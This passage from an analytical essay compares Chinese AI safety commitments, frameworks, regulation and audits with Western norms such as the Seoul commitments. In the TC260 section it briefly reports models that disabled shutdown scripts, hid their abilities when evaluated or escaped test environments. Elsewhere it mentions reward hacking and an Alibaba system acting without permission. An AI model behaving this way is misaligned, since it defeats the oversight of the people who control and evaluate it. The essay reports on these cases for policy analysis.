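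He also argues that Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea, in the Communist Party's own vocabulary, shortly before it joins an international effort on the same subject, because ideas with Chinese roots last longer in Chinese politics. In 2023, for example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. If the December commitments followed this pattern, more Chinese companies would have then signed the Seoul commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI did so within two months, but none of the large companies has followed.

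The shared language doesn't establish that the Chinese commitments drew on Seoul, because there were other possible sources. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), American companies had already promised "internal and external red-teaming" for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns such as biology and cyberattacks. CAICT's 2024 report also discusses those American commitments. A Chinese promise to red-team models could have come from either document, or from common practice in computer security. Thresholds and the duty to stop are distinctive to Seoul, and the Chinese commitments contain neither.

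What CAICT wrote around the same time is better evidence. Its December report accurately summarizes the Seoul commitments, including the parts the Chinese companies didn't adopt. When it later asked signatories how they were implementing their own commitments, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI. CAICT clearly studied the Western documents and wanted Chinese companies to learn from them, but it borrowed selectively and left out, among other things, the duty to stop.

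Singer infers that the commitments lack red lines because Beijing was counting on AI to strengthen the economy and didn't want to look restrictive. This is plausible, although CAICT's advice about cancelling risky deployments suggests that officials could discuss stopping without much trouble. A simpler explanation is that the seventeen signatories were in different businesses. A mobile operator, an antivirus company and two facial recognition firms have little use for a threshold on biological weapons, so a text that everyone could sign was likely to focus on subjects they had in common, such as data security. Both explanations may be partly right.

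A weak pledge can also turn into a binding rule. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to that work. If the December commitments go the same way, their wording and lack of thresholds will matter more than they would in most voluntary promises.

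### The July 2025 version

CAICT published a revised text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions on July 26, 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They published it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies. The *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* ("China AI Safety Commitments Framework"), as the revised text is titled, is another list of promises, not a safety framework of the kind the Seoul commitments require.

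The first five commitments barely changed. A new seventh commitment covers public education and training in AI skills, as well as international cooperation, including exchanges on how to identify and control risks. The more important change is in Commitment VI, where companies now promise to assess the misuse of AI in frontier fields more closely and to "prevent potential risks of their abuse in high-risk scenarios".

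This would matter for the company with the pathogen result. Helping a novice produce a pathogen is plainly misuse in a high-risk scenario, and a developer that released the weights anyway would struggle to argue that it had tried to prevent that misuse. The revised text still sets no threshold and doesn't explicitly require the developer to withhold the model.

The revision also removed the sentence in Commitment VI about agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which was the only direct reference to AI that people can't control. In its announcement, CAICT mentions only the additions.

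In Chinese, the preamble describes commitments to self-discipline as key to winning the trust of society (社会信任). In the English version, they help to gain "the trust of the international community". CAICT probably expected foreigners to read the English and wanted to reassure them.

It is less clear who signed the July text. The preamble names the association's members as the initiators, and the announcement lists institutions but no companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. That is thin evidence that DeepSeek had backed away from its promises. CAICT gives a number of signatories for the December 2024 commitments but none for the July text, so companies may not have had a separate document to sign. DeepSeek had signed the December commitments, and its absence in July doesn't cancel that signature.

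### Follow-up and the agent commitments

The December commitments had no deadline, but CAICT soon asked signatories to report by March 15, 2025, on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests, so that it could collect good practices for the rest of the industry. Concordia AI saw this request as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, even though CAICT could not enforce the commitments. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, including some on risk baselines.

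The AIIA has since turned to agents, a subject dropped from the July text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 Chinese companies signed agent-safety commitments under the AIIA's leadership in early February 2026. Interest in the subject jumped soon afterward, when an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China and several government agencies warned about its security. The AIIA responded by running security tests and collecting good practices from cloud providers, which host many of these agents.

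In its 2026 report, CAICT also suggests that the industry use tests, supervised trials and cooperation with third parties to verify what companies disclose and how well their measures work. The Seoul commitments contain no comparable plan for verification. CAICT's plan is still only a proposal, and such tests could confirm that a company meets its own baseline without showing whether that baseline covers severe risks.

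## Frameworks and thresholds written by Chinese state-backed bodies

Chinese institutions have written thresholds for severe risks, but not as part of the industry commitments. In July 2025, the month CAICT reissued those commitments, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework has "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and steps for developers to take as a model approaches a red line. It is voluntary, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as an example for AI developers to adopt.

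### Yellow lines and red lines

A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open-weight models, version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

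Developers have to consider three factors besides test scores when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold: the deployment environment (where people use the model and under what controls), the threat source (who or what might cause harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do without its safeguards). The companion document adds a fourth, society's resilience, which depends on things such as whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are ordering. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb.

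There is no formula for this. Tse and colleagues recommend "a holistic judgment", so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same model. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Any model | A model with open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The developer deploys it and keeps monitoring it | The developer publishes the weights, provided that altered copies would be acceptable too |
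| Yellow | The developer strengthens safeguards and controls deployment | The developer restricts the release or does it in stages |
| Red | The developer suspends development, deployment or both | The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

The red zone contains the duty to stop that CAICT left out of the industry commitments.

### Biology, from test to decision

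If the company in the earlier example, which plans to publish a model's weights in a month, had adopted the Shanghai framework, one of its biological red lines would be "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues name two of the tests for this red line. WMDP-Bio consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench covers practical research skills such as interpreting figures and working with laboratory protocols.

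If the model does very well on both tests, it is worth examining more closely, but choosing the right answers on a test does not show that it can guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

Because the company wants to publish the weights, it also has to test the model as an attacker would use it. It trains a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and measures how much that copy can do. Tse and colleagues consider this step necessary for any open-weight release. They also want the company to compare the result with what people can already do using other models and tools, since a model adds little risk if it only offers help that is already available.

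If the altered copy is clearly more helpful than anything already public, but a novice would still fail without an expert, the company would probably put the model in the yellow zone. More refusal training wouldn't return it to green. Researchers have broken state-of-the-art methods for removing dangerous knowledge by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts much longer, but the company would have had to do that before training.

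The company could still give vetted researchers access to the model, or offer it through its own interface while deciding whether to release the weights. If the copy could guide a novice through every step of producing a dangerous pathogen, the model would be in the red zone, and the company would have to cancel the release and re-evaluate the model. The December 2024 commitments alone would have allowed it to post the weights on schedule.

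The Shanghai laboratory applied the framework to models in July 2025 and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested the models in seven risk areas and found that none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry.

The framework implies that the developers of those models should have been controlling access to them, but anyone could already download several of them. Developers can also easily ignore a warning that applies to most models on the market. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covers five areas and leaves out biology and chemistry.

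### What the framework takes from the West

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from the Shanghai laboratory, introduced the yellow line to "complement and extend" existing approaches such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The title refers to safety and capability rising together, like a line at 45 degrees. WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench are American tests.

The dangers listed in the Shanghai framework also resemble those in Western frameworks. Most Western frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It is less clear whether the Shanghai framework borrowed its coverage of persuasion, because several developers added sections on harmful manipulation to their own frameworks in 2025, the same year it came out.

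This is better evidence of Western influence than timing alone, because the Chinese authors named the policy they were extending. But they were researchers, and borrowing from Anthropic's policy doesn't require them to delay a product.

Anthropic retreated from its pause commitment in February 2026. Five months later, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI kept their red lines in version 2.0, and the companion document of November 2026 still requires a developer to suspend a release in the red zone. The Chinese organizations evidently didn't need Anthropic's example to keep the idea, though they had much less to lose by keeping it than a company with a model to sell.

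### Zhipu joins in

Five people from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu wrote the companion document, so at least one Chinese company has now had some part in writing thresholds.

They argue that a developer should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer can't choose who uses an open-weight model or withdraw it after release. They also warn that several releases can together raise risk a lot even if each looks acceptable by itself. Both positions are stricter than anything in the Seoul commitments.

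Another passage lets open-weight developers take lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and industry self-governance, if their models are "well below the frontier", but "well below" is not defined. A Chinese company whose model is a few months behind the best closed ones could claim the lighter treatment, much as a Seoul signatory could claim that its models aren't at the frontier. The company's claim would be weaker if its model was the best one available to download.

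The authors also leave loss of control out of the risks they examine, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. I'm not fully convinced, since a developer can't switch off a misbehaving copy that someone has downloaded.

The document is guidance for developers in general, and Zhipu doesn't promise in it to hold back any particular model. It cites the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example, but Zhipu had decided to stage that release about three months earlier. The document therefore can't have prompted the decision, although Zhipu's staff may already have been discussing the same ideas.

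### The standards committee's three frameworks

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has overseen a separate series of documents from TC260, the national committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI and cybersecurity. TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists businesses among the contributors to the latest version, alongside research institutes and specialist bodies under the regulator.

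These documents list risks and countermeasures, with advice for everyone from model developers to ordinary users. Catastrophic risks take up only part of the text, which also covers problems such as biased training data and faulty robots.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) described loss of control as a future danger, in which AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Version 2.0, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to China Daily.

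A year later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) described it as already happening in tests. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities once they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

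Version 1.0 of TC260's framework warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Version 2.0 added that extremist groups might get such knowledge from models that can look up information, which would weaken existing controls. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares TC260's concerns about weapons and self-copying AI with the dangers in Anthropic's policy and finds that both address much the same threats.

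TC260 pays particular attention to cyber weapons in version 3.0. It warns that people could launch complex attacks with plain-language instructions, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might attack a system on its own. Four days before that version came out, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology.

TC260 recognizes the risks of open weights but has no strong remedy for them. Version 2.0 covered the misuse of open models, including by criminals who train malicious versions, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the countermeasure was weak. In version 3.0, TC260 writes that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't fix every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily check their safety rules.

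According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These measures would not stop someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

TC260 also has a system for grading risks, introduced in version 2.0. Version 3.0 grades them by the setting in which people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely people use it. Intelligence comes closest to a capability threshold. The other two criteria make sense for a hospital's diagnostic system or a popular chatbot, but they fit weapons risks badly. For example, a model could be extremely dangerous even if only one terrorist had downloaded its weights.

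### Does any of this bind developers?

No version of TC260's framework is binding. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that companies don't have to follow version 3.0, but regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them. Wen also thought following it would help a company win customers' trust, according to CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

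The testing behind it is also incomplete. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology center, said China still needed regular professional tests of models' safeguards and tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Another expert described a plan to combine self-assessment by companies, checks by third parties and spot checks by regulators.

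In version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and proposes to "actively study" agreed norms for catastrophic risks. The proposal suggests that officials don't think such norms exist yet, even though the Shanghai framework had been public for more than a year.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit. They presented it as China's version of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* as a coalition of existing institutions, with Tsinghua University at its center. Members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer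 scientist who won the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

The association has called for early-warning thresholds, the idea behind the Shanghai framework's yellow lines. Its leaders have the standing to propose such thresholds to foreign governments and senior Chinese officials, but they can't make companies adopt them.

Singer and colleagues found that the association's main role was to represent China abroad. It issued no binding rules and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Some of its members do run tests, which range from political content to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

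Singer and colleagues think the Communist Party may have supported the association largely because it wanted a place in international discussions. They also think the experts involved seem genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and both could easily be true.

The association may also be losing its international role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In version 3.0, TC260 names the new organization as a platform for international cooperation.

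### The test companies have to pass

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this covers general-purpose chatbots. Chinese regulators can therefore block a release, a power no government has under the Seoul commitments.

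TC260 set out the assessment in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025. In the 2024 version, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The other groups are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

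The company then puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. A third set has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of this set, which stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. The company also checks at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, and 98% must be acceptable.

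The document does tell companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no question bank or pass mark for these severe risks, so a company could meet every numerical requirement without testing for any of them.

The registration test also differs from a capability threshold because it measures how a chatbot answers questions, while a threshold depends on what the model could help someone do if its safeguards failed. A model might refuse every question about pathogens and pass the registration test while still containing all the dangerous knowledge, which matters much more once the weights are public.

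The requirement also applies to the service offered to the public and doesn't directly cover the publication of weights. The large Chinese developers run chatbots in China, so they have to deal with the regulator anyway. But their registration concerns that chatbot, and people anywhere may download the weights.

### Has the norm arrived through the state?

The framework norm may have reached China through the state, in which case companies will probably follow it when officials tell them to. The leadership of TC260's new AI safety group gives this reading some support. Concordia AI reported that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group and that CAICT's Wei Kai is one of its vice-chairs. The institutions behind the red lines and the industry commitments therefore have senior roles in writing technical standards. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating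 frontier risks in advance".

TC260 documents can also become binding in practice. Regulators now assess chatbot registrations against TC260's requirements, and Wen expects them to use version 3.0 in a similar way. The Carnegie Endowment thought version 2.0 might preview future standards and possibly regulations. If TC260 adopted the Shanghai red lines and regulators applied them before models launched, Chinese developers could face stricter limits than Western companies have accepted voluntarily.

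These texts may instead have left developers' decisions unchanged, and I think the current evidence favors this reading. The Shanghai framework and TC260's three frameworks are voluntary, the association can't compel anyone, and the compulsory test mostly covers content. The July 2025 results put most models in at least one yellow zone, but this did not affect the weights already in circulation. GLM-5.3 may be an exception, but Zhipu's restricted first release doesn't by itself show that any of these documents influenced the company.

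Chinese leaders may be undecided about AI safety. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker said that officials had raised the subject for discussion but hadn't "made up their mind" about it. The government's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, as the LessWrong essay points out. Its author infers that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon, but the list is weak evidence for that, since officials may only want a plan ready for an unlikely disaster.

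China has also drafted export controls on AI, so developers could face binding limits that have little to do with safety frameworks. The clearest sign that Western safety norms had reached developers through the state would be a test for dangerous capabilities in the registration process, with a score that blocks a launch. Chinese regulators can already refuse approval, so they would mainly need to agree on the test and extend the rule to published weights.

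## What Chinese companies have published

Chinese law doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework or the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and few have published either. According to a graded comparison of Chinese and Western companies, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no published framework in June 2026. By mid-September, nine leading Chinese developers had released 857 models and published safety results for 31 of them, according to a count of releases that is easy to misread.

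### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies, three of them Chinese. It is the fourth edition of a report card that the nonprofit issues about twice a year, and was published in July 2026 with evidence up to June 3. The institute chose the companies mainly from a public leaderboard of AI models in April. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no top-ten model at the time. The index does not cover Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent.

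The institute's staff first collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Some indicators are simple facts, such as whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, while others call for judgment, such as whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that is more capable than people. The staff read the companies' documents, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions about things companies rarely disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers and the terms on which outsiders test models before launch.

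Seven experts then graded the companies from A to F. The panel included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The reviewers graded only domains they knew well and measured companies against fixed standards, not against each other. They could decide which indicators mattered most within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains, so the framework domain makes up a sixth of the overall score. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

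The scores in this table are on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Framework published by June 3, 2026 | Signed Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
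| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | D- | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No | Yes |

(One passage in the Index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but a C+ starts at 2.3 and its score is just below that.)

The Chinese companies scored well below the top three American ones but above France's Mistral, which came last. Elon Musk's xAI also scored below Zhipu and Alibaba. Since the winter 2025 edition, Zhipu's overall grade had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. These changes are too small to mean much, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer between editions.

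Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks without having one. The reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams and signing industry commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic". xAI has a framework but got only a D, because the reviewers thought nobody at the company clearly had the authority to enforce it. The letter grades therefore understate the difference between a weak framework and no framework.

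The Chinese companies' overall grades are also higher than their publications alone would justify. Zhipu and Alibaba each earned a C- for current harms, a domain based largely on how their models perform in third-party safety tests. Meta got a D- in that domain. Without it, both Chinese companies' overall grades would have been closer to an F.

### What a framework would tell the public

The institute's evidence sheets set the companies' frameworks side by side, which makes gaps easier to see. One row covers how much harm each company considers unacceptable. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI counts an attack as catastrophic if it causes more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's separate legal compliance document uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in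 damage from a single incident, much like the definition in California's SB 53.

The next row covers how the company turns that tolerance into something its staff can test. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" capability levels and attaches safeguards to each. Meta describes a sequence of hacking tests in which a model that does well on simple challenges moves on to complex ones.

For Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute had only a line from the Chinese commitments about "realistic safety risk baselines" to put in the first row, and it wrote "Not Applicable" in the second. The public therefore can't find out from a framework what test result would make Alibaba keep a Qwen model's weights private, or who at the company would decide.

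Western frameworks are often weak on these questions too. Most of their thresholds are verbal descriptions, and the reviewers complained that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its own safety advisers. But outsiders can use a company's published framework to criticize it. The institute could criticize several American companies for weakening their pledges to pause because earlier versions were public. If Alibaba has an internal threshold and raises it next year, outsiders won't be able to see the change.

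The institute took seriously the objection that it is unfair to grade Chinese companies on a type of document that American companies invented. It gave the reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain, and it acknowledged that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with regulators instead. That defense is reasonable in some areas but weak for severe risks because, according to the same summaries, no binding national rule explicitly covers frontier AI risks or explains how to assess them.

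China also has a voluntary national standard on risk management that lists loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the sources of AI risk. A Chinese company could build a framework around that standard instead of copying Anthropic.

The allowance for Chinese law probably raised the three companies' grades. The institute says their ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It repeats that comment word for word for all three and gives them the same three recommendations, so the reviewers evidently had little company-specific material.

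### What the three companies do disclose

Zhipu was the only one of the three to answer the survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also answered, but Mistral did not, and neither did xAI, which had always answered before. The reviewers, who had access to Zhipu's answers, called it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited some of its arrangements for responding to incidents and for managing risks when its own staff use its models. The institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves, so this credit depends partly on Zhipu's answers being accurate.

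Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. A handful of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed too, but the institute found no signatures from the corporate leadership of the other eight companies. Zhang went further in public than the other executives, yet his company has no framework. Endorsing a ban that no government has imposed does little to restrict Zhipu, whereas a published threshold might one day stop it from releasing a model.

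Alibaba has separate safety efforts in its Qwen team and its security department. The Index's reviewers thought it was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in unintended ways. The Index mentions an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and the reviewers were satisfied with how the company handled it. Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, but this is the kind of information that the norm of reporting results is meant to produce.

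The institute lists no progress for DeepSeek, although the company does discuss safety. In October 2026, Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Such work can make a model safer, but it doesn't commit DeepSeek to any particular action if its next model turns out to be dangerous.

Chinese and American companies also differ in how they report misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish accounts of criminals and state-backed hackers using their models. For the Chinese companies, the institute could cite only legal duties, such as the requirement to remove unlawful AI-generated content and report it to the authorities, and the public normally doesn't see those reports. But OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, so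 a Chinese regulator may have a stronger right than an American one to be told about some problems.

### Who has kept the Seoul promise

Zhipu promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. In June 2026, the institute still found none. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it also described compliance worldwide as "patchy".

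As of METR's tally in December 2025, 12 of the 17 signatories from other countries had published a framework, and none of the three from China had. If nationality made no difference, the chance of all three Chinese companies being among the eight that hadn't published would be about 5%. That is suggestive, but three companies are a very small sample. Two of them also joined only days before the deadline, although they had ten months after it to write a framework.

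Mistral's case makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to nationality. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, operates in a region with strict AI rules, and has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework, but it still had no framework in June 2026. Like Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, it is known for open-weight models, and a serious threshold would sometimes require such a company to withhold a model's weights. The business model may therefore explain part of what looks like a Chinese pattern. It doesn't explain everything, because Meta also built its reputation on open weights and has published two frameworks.

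Publishing a framework is also only the first part of what the signatories promised. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Anthropic's status comes from its own survey answer. So Western companies have a better record than Chinese ones on publishing frameworks, which outsiders can easily check, but two years after Seoul, much of the evidence that Western companies follow their frameworks still came from the companies themselves.

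The Index covers the situation as of June 3, 2026, and Chinese companies have done more about safety since then. Zhipu has released GLM-5.3 in stages and helped write the guidance on open-weight models, and Concordia AI reported in October on a new safety department at ByteDance. The public cannot learn either company's own thresholds from any of this.

### The count of 857 releases

Companies can publish test results without having a framework, so the second audit covers different ground. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis reported on every model it could identify from nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Zhipu. Reuters covered the report, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes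 the main figures:

- 857 models released
- 31 with a published safety result that the researchers could match to that particular model (3.6%)
- 9 with such a result available at or before launch (1.1%)
- 813 with no safety disclosure at all (95%)

For each of the remaining 13 models, the company presumably published some safety information, such as a general description of its precautions, but no safety results for that model.

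The 3.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often Chinese companies publish results for the models that matter most. An average of 95 releases per company almost certainly includes many minor ones. Alibaba alone publishes Qwen in many sizes, and developers commonly release several versions of each size, such as one tuned for chat and another compressed to run on a laptop. If a company tests only the largest model in a family of ten and publishes the result, it has covered the most dangerous model but scores 10% in a count like this.

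If the 857 models fell into families of ten, a number chosen only for illustration, there would be about 86 families. If each of the 31 results came from a different family, 36% of families would have a published result, ten times the headline figure. The share would be lower if several results came from the same family, which seems likely because a company that publishes results often includes related models.

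Grouping by family changes the launch-day figure less. Even if all nine early results came from different families, only about one family in ten would have had a safety result by the time people could use it. It is fair to dismiss the 3.6%, but the record at launch would look good only under a much more generous assumption.

The long period also lowers the share. It makes little sense to fault a company for not following a norm in 2021, when it hardly existed. But even if half of the releases came before the Chinese commitments of December 2024 and all 31 results came afterward, the share for the later period would still be only about 7%.

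The count may make the companies look better than they should, because a published safety result might concern offensive language or how easily users can trick a chatbot. Results like these don't show whether the model can help with a biological weapon, so the number of releases with a published result on severe risks could be well below 31.

### The same question for flagship models

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese developers, so there is no Western percentage to compare with the 3.6%. The same method would probably produce low percentages for some Western companies too. Google and Meta have released many small models and variants, and probably not all of them have their own safety results.

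The risk assessment domain of the AI Safety Index is a better basis for comparison. It covers only each company's flagship model at the time, and it grades the assessments companies have carried out, not the ones they have promised. The Chinese flagships were Zhipu's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek's V3.2, all since replaced. All three companies got an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, they, like Mistral, gave the reviewers little or nothing of substance to assess.

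Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. They had documented their tests for dangerous abilities and explained how they tried to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by testing a version trained to be helpful without refusing. They also used outside testers and paid people to find flaws. So the gap between the leading American companies and the Chinese ones remains when small variants are excluded, and it is clearer than in the SemiAnalysis count.

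A C+ is still a mediocre grade. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, on its flagship model. Almost none had let an independent body review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in broad internal use for a period before outside testing finished. In practice, the Western norm is mostly for companies to test their own models and publish an account of the results, so a Chinese company could meet it without accepting an outside auditor.

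### Could the companies be testing in private?

China Economic Review notes that the developers may have run tests without publishing them. Some surely have, because companies must test a chatbot's answers before they can register it in China, and they don't normally publish the results. The lack of disclosure for 813 models therefore doesn't mean that all 813 went untested.

State bodies also test Chinese models, but the results they publish can be hard to use. In July 2025, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's newsletter post *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". But it anonymized most of the results, so someone downloading a Qwen model may be unable to find out whether it was rated high risk. Results like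 these show that testing happens, but they can't be credited to a specific model in a count like SemiAnalysis's.

There are also reasons to doubt that the companies have many unpublished results on severe risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around Shanghai's World AI Conference, describes Chinese frontier labs as generally treating safety as a matter of compliance. A lab with that attitude will run the tests its regulator requires, which are mostly about content. Several people also told the Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power leave the labs with fewer resources for testing. They had an interest in blaming the restrictions, but the complaint only makes sense if the labs really do test less than they should.

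My guess is that the leading Chinese developers test more than they publish, and that the unpublished testing leans toward banned content and ordinary security. The audits can't settle this because, as the institute admits, it often can't tell a company with poor transparency from one with poor practices.

A safety framework takes very little computing power to write, and secrecy is a weaker excuse for not publishing one than for not publishing test results. Detailed results could reveal trade secrets or show an attacker which questions a model answers best. A company can commit to withholding any model that lets a novice make a pathogen without disclosing either kind of information.

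Publication doesn't prove good practice either. When a company publishes a result, outsiders learn what it says it tested and can look for mistakes in the method, but they still can't tell whether a worse result would have delayed the launch. The timing of publication can also mislead. Some of the 22 results that appeared after launch may come from tests the company finished beforehand, and a company may publish a result on launch day that nobody with authority over the release has read.

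Testing a model without publishing the results is a bigger problem when the weights are open, because whoever runs the model has to choose the safeguards. A hospital or startup that downloads the model can't guard against a weakness that only the developer knows about.

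## What outside tests find in Chinese models

Once a company posts a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the company's help or permission. The American and British governments' testing centers have examined several Chinese models that came with little safety documentation, and Chinese organizations run their own tests. The leading Chinese models turn out to have safeguards, some of which improved a good deal during 2026. But these safeguards are mostly weaker than those on American models, and they depend heavily on who is running the model.

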